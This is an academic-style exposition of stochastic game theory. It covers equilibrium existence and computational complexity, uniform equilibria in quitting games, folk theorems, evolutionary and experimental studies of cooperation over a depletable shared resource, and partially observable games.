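Like this example, every discounted game with finitely many players, states and actions has a stationary equilibrium that is Markov perfect. Flesch and Solan (2022), in *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs*, credit Fink (1964) and Takahashi with extending Shapley's theorem to any finite number of players with any payoffs.

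Shapley's contraction argument no longer works, because a one-shot general-sum game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so there is no single number to put in place of "val". The proof uses a fixed-point theorem instead. As in MIT's *Stochastic Games Supplement*, we begin with an arbitrary profile of stationary strategies and calculate each player's expected payoff from every state. One way to complete the argument adapts Nash's proof for one-shot games:

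1. For every player, state and action, calculate what the player would get by taking that action once and then returning to the profile.
2. If this is more than the player gets from the profile, call the difference the action's gain. Otherwise its gain is 0.
3. Add each action's gain to its current probability, and then rescale so that the probabilities in each state again add up to 1.

This turns any stationary profile into another one. Suppose both players restrain with probability 0.8 when the resource is rich and never when it is depleted. Restraining once has a gain of about 0.07, which raises the probability of restraint in the rich state to 0.813. If they start from 0.7 instead, overusing has a gain, and the probability of restraint falls to 0.61.

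The rule is continuous, meaning that small changes in the profile cause only small changes in the result, and the set of stationary profiles is closed, bounded and convex. By Brouwer's theorem, the rule therefore leaves some profile unchanged. All gains are 0 in that profile. A player's expected payoff in a state is an average over the actions that the player uses there, so at least one of those actions does no better than the average and has no gain. If some other action had a gain, rescaling would lower the probability of the first one and change the profile.

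So no player can gain by changing one action and then returning to the profile. When the others' stationary strategies are fixed, each player faces a Markov decision process, and the player's expected payoffs therefore satisfy its Bellman equation. This means no other strategy can do better, even one that uses memory.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the three steps leave some profile unchanged, but not that repeating them leads to such a profile. In the example, the adjustments move away from the equilibrium at 0.745 on both sides.

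The argument also requires finitely many states. According to Levy, later work extended the result to countably many states, and a published proof for general state spaces contained an error. Levy's two counterexamples showed that the result can fail with a continuum of states, even when there are finitely many players and actions.

In the first counterexample, the state includes an infinite sequence of bits, each +1 or −1, and the sequence loses its first bit at every stage. One player at a time chooses between L and R. If the first bit is +1, that player wants to match the next player's action, and if it is −1, the player wants to do the opposite. In an equilibrium with pure choices, changing any single bit, however far ahead, would have to reverse the current player's action. But a strategy must be measurable for expected payoffs to be defined, and any measurable rule can be approximated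 using finitely many bits, so no such rule can react to every bit in this way. Randomising does not avoid the problem, because Levy designs the payoffs so that, whatever mixture the next player uses, the current player strictly prefers one action in at least one of the two possible preceding states.

This game, whose transitions are deterministic, does not even have stationary ε-equilibria when ε is small, and the same is true if we slightly change its payoffs, transition probabilities or discount factor. Many economic models add noise to the transitions, which restores stationary ε-equilibria, but Levy's second counterexample shows that an exact stationary equilibrium can still fail to exist, whatever the discount factor. Equilibria in strategies with memory exist in both settings, but a continuum of states can rule out equilibria in simpler strategies.

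### Computing stationary equilibria

Fink's theorem leaves open how long it takes to find an equilibrium. Even in a one-shot game with two players, finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in PPAD, the class of search problems introduced earlier. A coarse correlated equilibrium of a one-shot game is much easier to find, because a linear program can compute one. This does not settle whether they are also easy to find in stochastic games.

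In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved that approximating a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD. The result holds with two players, a discount factor of 1/2 and a fixed allowed error, provided the equilibrium condition applies from every state. If the condition applies only from a given starting distribution, they proved hardness for an allowed error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of states. For a fixed error, their proof of hardness in this case relies on an unproven conjecture about PPAD.

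Their proof uses turn-based games. Only one player chooses in each state, so there are no simultaneous choices to correlate, and coarse correlated equilibria coincide with Nash equilibria. It is therefore enough to show that stationary Nash equilibria are hard to find. The proof starts from a network of arithmetic gates that may contain loops. Solving the network means finding numbers between 0 and 1 that approximately satisfy every gate, a problem already known to be PPAD-complete (both in PPAD and PPAD-hard).

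Daskalakis and colleagues build a few states for each gate. The probability with which a player chooses action 1 in a given state represents a number in the network, and the payoffs and transitions make any probability that doesn't fit the gate unprofitable. Any equilibrium of the game therefore solves the network. The construction is simplest with a separate player for each state. Reducing it to two players takes extra work, because payoffs that make one gate work could interfere with another gate whose states belong to the same player.

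*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that finding an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is also PPAD-complete in simultaneous-move games where two players affect the payoffs but only one controls the transitions. This holds even with two actions per player and a fixed discount factor. Because the proof has to deal with strongly correlated strategies, which the earlier turn-based proof rules out, the difficulty is not a side effect of taking turns.

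The source of the difficulty is the requirement that play in a state be the same at every visit. Play in state A must suit what happens in state B, which must suit what happens in state A. If strategies may also depend on the stage number, this loop disappears, and we can work backwards:

1. Pick a last stage H late enough that everything after it carries little weight.
2. At stage H, use the linear program to find a coarse correlated equilibrium of each state's one-shot game.
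3. At stage H − 1, do the same with the discounted payoffs from stage H added to the table, and continue back to the first stage.

Daskalakis and colleagues set H to log(1/ε)/(1 − δ), so that later stages carry at most a fraction ε of the total weight. For δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, about 46 stages are enough. Dropping stationarity in this way makes both correlated and coarse correlated equilibria easy to compute. Nash equilibria remain hard to compute in general, because finding one for the one-shot game at each stage is already hard.

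The equilibrium we find may not be a good one. In the shared-resource game, the last stage is a prisoner's dilemma in either state, so both players overuse and get 0. This leaves no future payoffs to protect in the stage before, so that stage is a prisoner's dilemma too, and so is every earlier one. The procedure therefore always returns constant overuse, worth 0, although the same game without a last stage has an equilibrium worth 10.

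### Equilibria without discounting

The existence proof for discounted games uses Brouwer's theorem, and it fails for long-run averages because these do not always change continuously with the players' strategies. Suppose both players restrain with probability p when the resource is rich and overuse it when it is depleted. The long-run average is 1 if p = 1, but it is 0 for every p below 1 because someone eventually overuses the resource.

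As in the zero-sum case, the most useful goal is a strategy profile that works for all sufficiently long games. Solan's *Uniform Equilibrium* calls a list of payoffs, one for each player and starting state, a uniform equilibrium payoff if, for every ε > 0, a single profile is an ε-equilibrium with payoffs within ε of those on the list. The same profile must do this in every finite game that is long enough and in every discounted game with δ close enough to 1.

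Such a profile is useful because nobody knows discount factors exactly. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, gives the example of countries deciding how much to cut emissions, each unsure how much the others value the future and often divided internally. Neyman proves that if a game has uniform equilibrium payoffs, finitely many regions cover all time preferences that never weight a later stage more than an earlier one. Within each region, a single profile is an ε-equilibrium for every time preference, and its payoffs are nearly constant.

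Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite two-player game has a uniform equilibrium payoff. Flesch and Solan explain that the proof has two parts. One part deals with games in which both players get 0 until play reaches an absorbing state, one player's payoffs in absorbing states are all positive, and that player can force play to reach one. The other part reduces every two-player game to games of this kind, using groups of states that the players can move around in together and that neither wants to leave on their own. In each such group, either there is already an ε-equilibrium or the players can leave jointly, with chosen probabilities for where they go next. They enforce the agreement by statistically testing each other's actions and punishing anyone who fails. Flesch and Solan extended the theorem to any bounded, measurable payoff that does not depend on how play began.

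With three players, equilibria can be quite different. In a 1997 example by Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, each player either continues or quits at every stage. Play ends as soon as someone quits, and if nobody ever does, everyone gets 0.

| Who quits | Payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, 3, 0 |
| 2 only | 0, 1, 3 |
| 3 only | 3, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 0 |
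| 1 and 3 | 0, 1, 1 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 |

If nobody planned to quit, any player would gain by quitting for a payoff of 1. If only player 1 ever quit, player 3 would get 0 and would rather quit immediately, which guarantees 1. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze proved that no stationary profile is an equilibrium, or even an ε-equilibrium for small ε.

The players can take turns instead. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 at the first stage, player 2 at the second, player 3 at the third, and then the cycle repeats. The expected payoffs g satisfy

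g = ½(1, 3, 0) + ¼(0, 1, 3) + ⅛(3, 0, 1) + ⅛g,

so g = (1, 2, 1). If player 1 continues at the first stage, the same cycle begins one player later, and the expected payoffs become (1, 1, 2). Player 1 thus gets 1 from either action and is willing to randomise. Player 2 expects 2 from waiting at the first stage and only 1/2 from quitting, and player 3 expects 1 either way. No one gains by deviating.

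Solan proved in 1999 that every three-player absorbing game has a uniform equilibrium payoff. An absorbing game has only one state that play can leave, as in the example. Solan takes stationary equilibria of slightly modified discounted games and studies their limit as δ approaches 1. If play reaches an absorbing state under the limiting strategies, they are close to an equilibrium. Otherwise, the players mostly follow them but deviate with small probabilities, sometimes in a cycle.

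This approach fails with four players. *Quitting games* (Solan and Vieille, 2001) gives a game in which players 1 and 2 are partners, and so are players 3 and 4. A player who quits alone gets 1, the quitter's partner gets 4 and the other two get 0. The simplest equilibrium repeats every two stages. At odd stages, player 1 quits with probability about 0.25 and player 3 with probability about 0.27, and at even stages players 2 and 4 do the same. At an odd stage, player 1 gets 1 by quitting, whether or not player 3 also quits. Continuing yields 0 if player 3 quits, and otherwise an expected payoff of about 1.36 from the next stage onwards, because player 2 may then quit. Player 3 continues with probability about 0.735, and 0.735 × 1.36 is about 1, so player 1 is indifferent between quitting and continuing.

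Solan and Vieille proved that, for small ε, this game has no stationary ε-equilibrium and none in which every player's probability of quitting stays close to 0. The limiting strategies used in earlier proofs therefore do not help here, and the players must quit with substantial probabilities that change from stage to stage.

Solan reports a theorem, proved with Vieille, that every finite stochastic game with any number of players has a uniform correlated equilibrium payoff. The players use a coordinating device that sends them private signals at every stage. It bases these signals on its earlier ones and does not need to observe play. The players punish only those who disobey. For absorbing games, one round of private signals before play is enough. Public signals are enough for quitting games, where each player can only continue or quit, the stage payoff is 0 until someone quits, and the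 final payoffs depend only on who quits.

For games with more than two players and no device, the general question is whether a uniform equilibrium payoff always exists. Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, called a close variant of it "one of the main open problems in game theory". Their paper settles the question for another class of absorbing games, in which everyone gets 0 until absorption and a positive payoff afterwards. The theorem also requires that every connected set of joint actions that keep the game going include a case where either of two players can switch from A to B without ending the game if the other stays at A, but the game may end if both switch. Quitting games don't meet this condition, because any one player can end them.

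Results from 2026 leave the same gap. Ashkenazi-Golan, Krasikov and colleagues (2026), in *The APS approach for undiscounted quitting games*, characterise some of the payoffs that subgame-perfect ε-equilibria can produce in quitting games, but do not show that every quitting game has such an equilibrium. Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026), in *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, study stopping games, which generalise quitting games by letting the payoffs vary with time and random events. They prove that ε-equilibria exist for any number of players if the players keep observing enough fresh randomness, because shared observations such as an endless series of coin tosses can replace the device's public signals. The extra randomness is unnecessary with three players, but they do not know whether it is needed with more. Quitting games provide no such observations,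 so the theorem for any number of players does not cover them.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 does not appear to have settled the matter. None of the results that Fortnow (2026) highlights from the release in *Open No More* concerns equilibria, and the manuscripts on mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games mentioned earlier are about algorithms for zero-sum games. A general theorem for finite stochastic games would cover quitting games, but Simon and colleagues, in a paper dated 6 November, a month after the release, cite only the existence result with public signals for those games. Neyman, in a paper dated July 2026 and posted in November, also describes the general question as open.

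No one has found a finite stochastic game without a uniform equilibrium payoff. The closest thing to evidence that one might exist comes from continuous-time games in which players can quit at any instant. Simon and colleagues cite a three-player game of this kind, with payoffs that never change, that has no ε-equilibrium when ε is small.

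## When a changing environment supports cooperation

In the shared-resource game, a player who overuses the resource gains 1 immediately but may lose more later, because the other player may respond by overusing it too and because restraint yields a lower payoff once the resource is depleted. We can study each effect separately by removing the other. If the other player always shows restraint, only depletion can deter overuse, and we have already seen that it is never enough on its own. To study the other player's response alone, we keep the resource in one state forever.

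For each of three strategies, the table gives the lowest discount factor at which it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium for both players to use that strategy. Under the trigger strategy, a player limits their use of the resource until someone overuses it, and then overuses it forever.

| Strategy of both players | Resource always rich | Shared-resource game | Resource always depleted |
|---|---|---|---|
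| Always restrain | never | never | never |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | never | 0.656 | never |
| Trigger | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.833 |

Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player who overuses a rich resource gets 2, then 0 while both players overuse it, then 0.2 while both restore it, and 1 from then on. Continued restraint would have given the player 1 in every round. Overuse therefore gains the player 1 at first, followed by discounted losses of δ and 0.8δ², which together outweigh the gain when δ is at least 0.656. If the resource could not deteriorate, the only loss would be δ, which is always below 1 and so could not outweigh the gain.

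Deterioration makes a short punishment severe enough to deter overuse, so the players can forgive each other, which helps if they make mistakes. With δ = 0.9, after one accidental overuse, two players using win-stay, lose-shift can still expect 8.28, while two trigger players get 0 from the next stage on. Deterioration does not help the trigger strategy in a rich resource, because permanent overuse gives both players 0 in either state.

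Memory also lets players restore a resource that starts out depleted. If two trigger players start in the depleted state with δ = 0.9, restoring the resource together is worth 9.2 to each, as before. A player who overuses it instead gets 1.2 and then nothing. Joint recovery is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/2. No pure stationary equilibrium achieves it, because immediate forgiveness makes overuse profitable, as we saw earlier.

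### What patient players can sustain

According to the folk theorem for repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain any payoffs that they can jointly produce and that give each player more than the others can hold that player to. Dutta (1995) extended this result in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, for players who see one another's actions. Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2009), in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games*, which appeared in a journal in 2011, extended it further to players who see the state but may get only noisy public signals about the actions. Their theorem has four conditions:

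- The players can jointly produce the same long-run average payoffs from every initial state.
- The lowest long-run average to which the others can hold a player is also the same from every initial state.
- The payoffs that meet the folk theorem's two requirements fill a region with an interior, which for two players means an area and not just a line.
- The next state and the public signal reveal enough about what the players did.

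To check the last condition for two players, we fix the second player's action and write one row for each action of the first player, listing the probabilities of everything the players could publicly observe after a stage. These rows must be linearly independent, so that any change in the first player's behaviour changes the probabilities. The same must hold with the roles reversed. We then combine both players' rows into one matrix, whose rank must be one less than the number of rows for at least one pair of mixed actions in each state. This lets observers tell who deviated. The condition holds automatically if everyone sees the actions.

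The set of equilibrium payoffs then approaches the whole region as δ approaches 1. The first two conditions hold in every irreducible game. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) defines a game as irreducible if no single player can prevent play from reaching any state. The shared-resource game is not irreducible, since either player can keep the resource depleted. It still meets all four conditions if the players see each other's actions. Together they can move from either state to the other in one stage, and each can hold the other's payoff to 0 from either state.

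Very patient players can therefore sustain almost any pair of average payoffs in the area with corners (0, 0), (1.1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1.1). For example, they get (0, 1.1) if both restrain for half of the time and only the first player restrains for the other half, in long blocks. The theorem shows that full cooperation is possible, but so are near-total exploitation of one player and complete depletion. It also doesn't cover how players would arrive at these outcomes.

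Players can sometimes sustain cooperation by observing only the state, not each other's actions. In an example by Hörner and colleagues, there are two states, and each player acts in only one of them. Action L gives both players 1, while R gives the acting player 0 and the other 3. Play stays in the same state with probability 0.1 after L and 0.9 after R. A player who chooses L gets more now and is more likely to move play to the other player's state, where they get at least 1 whatever the other does. If both always choose R, however, they average 1.5 each. Patient players can sustain this average because switching to L makes the state change more often, which the other player can observe. If L and R led to the same transition probabilities, the only equilibrium payoff would be 1 each.

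The theorem can fail to hold when changes are irreversible. Hilbe and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the first player to defect alone moves the game to an absorbing state, where the defector gets the highest payoff for ever and the other player the lowest. The other player cannot punish the defector afterwards, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome, however patient the players are.

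The theorem also relies on an assumption about time that fits some resources poorly. *Equilibrium Payoffs in Stochastic Games with Gradual State Changes* points out that if players become more patient while the transition probabilities stay fixed, the discounted time it takes to change state shrinks to zero. A fish stock that needs twenty years to recover is then treated as recovering almost immediately. *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes* (Pęski and Wiseman, 2015) proves a folk theorem for a different limit, in which stages become shorter but the discount rate and the rate of state changes stay fixed in real time.

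### Cooperation in an imitating population

Hilbe and colleagues replaced rational players with a population of 100 individuals who copy one another. Each individual has a memory-one strategy, such as win-stay, lose-shift. At every step, everyone plays the whole stochastic game against everyone else, and the model then picks a learner and a role model at random. With a small probability μ, the learner tries a random new strategy. Otherwise, the learner copies the role model with probability

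1/(1 + exp(−β(role model's payoff − learner's payoff))),

where β is the strength of selection. At β = 1, which they used for two-player games, a learner copies a role model whose payoff is higher by 1 about 73% of the time, and one with the same payoff half the time. Payoffs are long-run averages without discounting. Players who intend to restrain overuse the resource by mistake with probability 0.001, and the reverse mistake is equally likely.

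Hilbe and colleagues used this set-up to simulate the shared-resource game 100 times with μ = 0.002. The populations quickly approached full cooperation, but cooperation stayed low when the resource was always rich or always depleted. So protecting a resource from any damage can make people less cooperative, even though it doesn't make joint restraint less valuable.

The reason is again win-stay, lose-shift. Let b₁ and b₂ be the benefits of restraint to the other player in the rich and depleted states, and c its cost. Let q₂ and q₀ be the probabilities that the next state is rich after joint restraint and after joint overuse. If these probabilities do not depend on the current state, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium when

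(2q₂ − q₀)b₁ + (1 − 2q₂ + q₀)b₂ ≥ 2c.

The condition omits the effect of one player overusing the resource alone, because both players then overuse it at the next stage and get 0 in either state. With b₁ = 2, b₂ = 1.2 and c = 1, the left-hand side must be at least 2.

| State after joint restraint | State after joint overuse | Left-hand side |
|---|---|---|
| rich | depleted | 2.8 |
| rich | rich | 2.0 |
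| depleted | depleted | 1.2 |
| depleted | rich | 0.4 |

Each row covers two transition rules, which differ in what happens when only one player overuses the resource. In the simulations, only the two rules in the first row led to substantial cooperation. Players spent most of their time in the rich state under six of the eight rules, so a resource in good condition is poor evidence that its users are cooperating. When b₁ was close to 3, almost full cooperation evolved under all four rules in the first two rows.

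The feedback can also be more or less severe. In a game with four players and five states, each player decides whether to pay 1 into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor and shared equally, and the factor depends on how many players contributed at the previous stage.

| Feedback | Factor after 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 contributions | Cooperation rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1.6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.90 | 0.537 |
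| Gradual | 1.6, 1.45, 1.3, 1.15, 1 | 0.77 | 0.459 |
| Delayed | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1 | 0.68 | 0.401 |
| None | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 | 0.15 | 0.089 |

Average payoffs are highest in the harshest environment and lowest in the most generous one. Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium in the first three cases, but players who never contribute do worst against it when the damage is immediate, so they are least likely to take over in that case.

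### Slow recovery and permanent collapse

If a depleted resource recovers only with some probability q after joint restraint, players lose more by overusing it. Hilbe and colleagues found that average payoffs were highest at an intermediate q when b₁ = 1.9 and b₂ = 1.4. One strategy that threatens a population of win-stay, lose-shift players is to overuse the resource, join in one stage of mutual overuse, restrain once and then overuse it again. This strategy earns an average of 0.77 if recovery is certain and 0.63 if q = 0.2, while the population earns 0.9.

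Recovery must remain possible, though. It takes an average of only 24 random new strategies before one displaces win-stay, lose-shift when q = 0, compared with about 930 when q = 1.

A risk of permanent collapse can sustain restraint even if nobody retaliates. Suppose overuse by one or both players destroys a rich resource for good with probability q, and the other player always restrains. Overusing it once gains 1 and puts future payoffs worth δ/(1 − δ) at risk. Restraint is therefore optimal if q is at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is 11% for δ = 0.9 and 1% for δ = 0.99. For δ below 1/2, even certain collapse does not deter overuse. Constant overuse by both players remains an equilibrium for any δ, because one player's restraint does not reduce the risk if the other keeps overusing the resource.

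This risk can lower payoffs when players make mistakes. In simulations with δ = 0.999, Hilbe and colleagues found that a higher risk of collapse led to more cooperation, but payoffs peaked at a small positive risk because an accidental overuse could also end the game. With almost no risk, most players used Grim, a strategy that shows restraint only after joint restraint. A population of Grim players got only a third of the maximum payoff because any mistake led to lasting overuse.

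*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) considers learning agents who see only the current state, in a game with the same transitions as the shared-resource game. A pattern of behaviour is stable if, in each state, an agent expects more from the action it usually takes than from the alternative. With our payoffs, the only stable symmetric patterns are the two pure stationary equilibria found earlier, in which agents either always overuse the resource or show restraint only when it is rich. These agents can therefore maintain a rich resource without remembering past actions, but they cannot reliably restore a depleted one.

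Cooperation and the resource can also rise and fall together. *Learning enables adaptation in cooperation for multi-player stochastic games* (2020) reports persistent oscillations when cooperating is the better choice in the degraded state. Cooperation then restores the resource, which makes defection attractive again. This cycle cannot happen in the same way in the shared-resource game, because overuse has the higher immediate payoff in both states.

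### Knowing the state of the resource

Kleshnina and colleagues asked whether populations cooperate more when players know the current state. They compared memory-one strategies that can use the state with strategies that depend only on the last joint action. In the shared-resource game, knowing the state makes no difference because the last joint action already reveals it.

Knowing the state of the resource makes a large difference in the time-out game, where a depleted resource recovers after one stage whatever the players do. With b₁ = 1.8, b₂ = 1.3 and c = 1, informed populations consistently learned to cooperate, while uninformed ones mostly defected. An uninformed player who overuses the resource against win-stay, lose-shift gets 1.8 and then 0, which is more than the 1.6 from restraining twice. Informed players can prolong the punishment by continuing to overuse the resource when it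 recovers and resuming restraint only during the next time-out. The deviating player then gets 1.8 + 0 + 0 + 0.3 = 2.1 over four stages, compared with 3.2 from continued restraint.

The result reverses under a small change to the rules, where a depleted resource recovers only when at least one player shows restraint. Ordinary win-stay, lose-shift is then an equilibrium even when players have no information about the state. Populations with this information still cooperate, but less than those without it. They drift towards strategies that differ from win-stay, lose-shift in ways that rarely matter, and defectors can invade some of these strategies.

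Kleshnina and colleagues found that, among the 64 two-state games with deterministic transitions, information made no difference in 21 and helped in a clear majority of the rest. Ignorance had a sizeable advantage in only two games, and only under some parameters. Under extremely weak selection, information instead helps in 16 games, hurts in 16 and has no effect in 32. These effects can be tiny. For example, if recovery after joint restraint has probability q, ignorance raises the cooperation rate by 3q(1 − q)/(64(1 + q)), which is less than one percentage point for every q.

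### How far the results depend on the model

Whether cooperation needs a changing resource depends on the discount factor δ. Hilbe and colleagues found substantial cooperation for δ between 0.9 and 0.99 even when the resource was always rich or always depleted. These games last 10 to 100 stages on average, and a player makes a mistake only once in 1,000 stages, so Grim works well. The changing resource is essential only when games last long enough for mistakes to become likely. At δ = 0.9, the value used in most of our examples, reciprocity alone was enough to sustain cooperation in these simulations.

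Weak selection and frequent random experimentation both push the cooperation rate towards 50%, whatever the game. They therefore raise cooperation in a game where defection normally wins, but not through reciprocity or the environment. A cooperation rate near 50% is hard to interpret unless we also know how it responds to payoffs. By contrast, once players make mistakes more than about 10% of the time, they can no longer single out defectors for punishment, and defection takes over in the shared-resource game too. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, found that changing the mutation rate, the replacement rate or memory can also switch evolution from cooperation to defection in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma.

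Restricting players to memory-one strategies affects some conclusions more than others. The equilibrium condition for win-stay, lose-shift holds against every deviation, including those that use a longer memory. It is less certain which strategy spreads, because that depends on which other strategies are available. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* recommends sets of strategies that are unbiased and computationally equivalent. The set in Hilbe and colleagues' model includes every pure response to the last joint action, so it does not favour cooperative rules by construction. Allowing randomised memory-one strategies gave similar results. But the work on information shows that giving players more strategies can reduce cooperation.

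The model also assumes that everyone meets everyone else. In such a population, cooperation dies out if players interact only once and defection is better in every state, even if the environment responds to their actions. Cooperation can survive on a network, where players meet only their neighbours. *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (2019) considers individuals who each have k neighbours and always either cooperate or defect. Cooperation succeeds if b/c > k − k′, where k′ measures the effect of the changing game. Small differences between the games can lower this threshold considerably, because clusters of cooperators play the more valuable game with one another.

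Two recent papers extend the network models. In *Evolutionary Cooperation with Game Transitions via Markov Decision Chain in Networked Population* (2025), the players' strategies affect the next state only indirectly, by determining which random process governs the environment. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) allows any number of games, with transition probabilities that depend on whether zero, one or two players in a pair cooperate. It assumes weak selection, so the games have only a small effect on which strategies spread.

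### Experiments with people

Vespa and Wilson (2019) tested the effect of transition rules on people in *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games*. Pairs of participants played a prisoner's dilemma with a low-payoff and a high-payoff state, and each game continued after every round with probability 0.75, for an average of four rounds. The experiment compared three transition rules:

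- **Endogenous:** play starts in the low state, moves to the high state after joint cooperation and returns to the low state only after joint defection.
- **Exogenous:** play starts in the low state, and a fair lottery picks the state in every later round.
- **Static:** a fair lottery picks the state at the start, and it never changes.

Each rule had an easy and a difficult version, and each participant played only one of the six treatments. The difficult version paid $0.50 more for defecting against a cooperator in the high state and $0.50 less for being the lone cooperator. All other payoffs were the same. In all six treatments, the only Markov perfect equilibrium is to defect in both states, so a theory based on stationary strategies predicts no differences between them.

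In the easy version, strategies that use the history can sustain joint cooperation in both states under every rule, but in the difficult version they can do so only under the endogenous rule.

Participants' behaviour fitted the second set of predictions. Making the game harder barely changed cooperation under the endogenous rule but reduced it substantially under the other two. In the easy version, the endogenous and exogenous rules produced broadly similar behaviour. These results match a pattern in the evolutionary simulations, where the changing resource matters most when cooperation is valuable but otherwise hard to sustain. The feedback in the experiment was milder than in the shared-resource game because one defector alone could not end the high state.

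Under the static rule, low-state games were identical in the easy and difficult versions, and participants initially played them the same way. But as participants in the difficult version gained experience of the high state, they also began to cooperate less in the low state, which was harder to explain. Under the exogenous rule, many pairs cooperated in the low state at first, stopped after someone defected in the high state, and did not resume when the low state returned. Equilibrium theory allows players to cooperate in one state and defect in the other, but these participants found it difficult to treat the two states separately.

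Other experiments give a more mixed picture of how people use history. Vespa and Wilson note that stationary equilibrium strategies describe behaviour well in several dynamic games with many states. *Cooperation in stochastic games* (2025) reports an experiment with a stochastic version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Once participants had enough experience, they cooperated more in treatments where beliefs about the future favoured cooperation. The experiment found some evidence that they cooperated and defected when equilibrium theory predicts, but stronger evidence that they responded to past actions in ways no equilibrium accounts for.

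## When players cannot see the whole state

In almost every game so far, all players have known the current state and seen one another's past actions. A real fishing crew can't see the fish below the surface or what is in the other crew's hold. It knows its own catch and perhaps has a sonar reading, while the other crew has different evidence about the same lake.

A partially observable stochastic game adds three things to the standard model:

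- a set of possible signals for each player
- an observation function, which gives the probability of every combination of signals, given the joint action and the state it led to
- a probability distribution over initial states, which all players know

Each player sees only their own signals and actions, so a strategy now gives action probabilities for every possible history of those signals and actions. The observation function assigns probabilities to combinations of players' signals because their errors can be correlated, for example when the same murky water distorts both sonar readings.

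If all players receive the same payoff, the game is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Garrido-Merchán notes that the only change is in what to look for. Players who share a payoff have a best joint strategy, whereas players with different payoffs have only equilibria.

### One agent needs only a belief

Suppose a lone fisher uses a lake that is equally likely to be rich or depleted, and a sonar reading is right 80% of the time. After one "rich" reading, the fisher believes the lake is rich with probability 0.8. A second "rich" reading raises this to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, while a "depleted" one returns it to 0.5. If the stock changes between readings, the fisher also updates this belief with the transition probabilities at each step.

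The fisher can then forget the readings and keep only the belief, which contains everything in them that bears on the future. The problem becomes a Markov decision process whose states are beliefs, and the Bellman equation applies again. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and planning is much harder than when the state is visible. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) cites the result that exact planning for one agent is PSPACE-hard even if the signals involve no randomness. PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as every problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory.

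### Two crews with private readings

Suppose the shared-resource game has δ = 0.9 and starts in the rich state. The crews cannot see the stock or each other's catch, and they learn their payoffs only when the game ends. After every stage, each crew gets a private reading of the stock that is right with probability 0.9, independently of the other's. Both plan to use a trigger strategy, in which each crew restrains its use until its own first "depleted" reading and overuses the resource from then on.

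Suppose the row crew restrains at the first stage and then reads "depleted". It expects the column crew to have restrained too, in which case the stock must be rich and the reading wrong, even though the reading alone would be strong evidence of depletion. The column crew has then read "rich" with probability 0.9 and, if so, is about to restrain again. Under these beliefs, the row crew should ignore its reading, because it expects about 3.49 from carrying on as if it had read "rich" and about 1.91 from starting the punishment.

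The column crew can work this out too. If the row crew will dismiss a "depleted" reading as an error, the column crew can overuse the resource without being punished. If the row crew realises that, it can no longer assume that the column crew held back. The trigger strategy is therefore no longer an equilibrium at this discount factor, although it was one when everyone saw the stock.

Each crew therefore needs a belief about what the other has seen, as well as about the stock, because what the other has seen determines what it will do. The other crew's beliefs about the first matter for the same reason. Garrido-Merchán credits Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) with a formal model of this hierarchy of beliefs, and notes that in general no finite summary of a player's history is enough.

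### A shared goal does not remove the problem

Conflicting interests caused some of the crews' trouble, but private information also hurts players whose interests align. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability, and two rescuers each get a private signal that is right with probability 0.8. They score 10 if both enter the correct door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and p if they split up.

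A rescuer whose signal points left believes with probability 0.8 that the left door is correct, but expects the partner's signal to agree with probability only 0.68. If both follow their signals, they both choose the correct door with probability 0.64, both choose the wrong one with probability 0.04, and are separated with probability 0.32, so their expected score is 6 + 0.32p. With p = −2 this is 5.36, close to the 6 that a planner who saw both signals could achieve. With p = −20 it is −0.4. Whenever p is below −18.75, the rescuers do better to ignore their signals and always enter the same door, for an expected score of 0. The signals are equally accurate in every case, so whether they are worth using depends on the penalty for being separated.

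### How hard planning becomes

With two signals and two actions per stage, two agents have 16,384 pure joint strategies over three stages and more than a billion over four. The number grows doubly exponentially with the number of stages, and no general method avoids this growth. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, studies whether some joint strategy earns at least a given undiscounted total over a fixed number of stages.

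| Who decides | What they see | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | the state | P-complete |
| One agent | signals | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents with one payoff | private signals that together reveal the state | NEXP-complete |
| Two or more agents with one payoff | private signals | NEXP-complete |

NEXP contains the problems whose yes-answers have proofs that we can check in exponential time. The table assumes fewer stages than states. Longer games are at least as hard, but the upper bounds may not hold for them. P and NEXP are known to differ, so the decentralised problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P equals NP.

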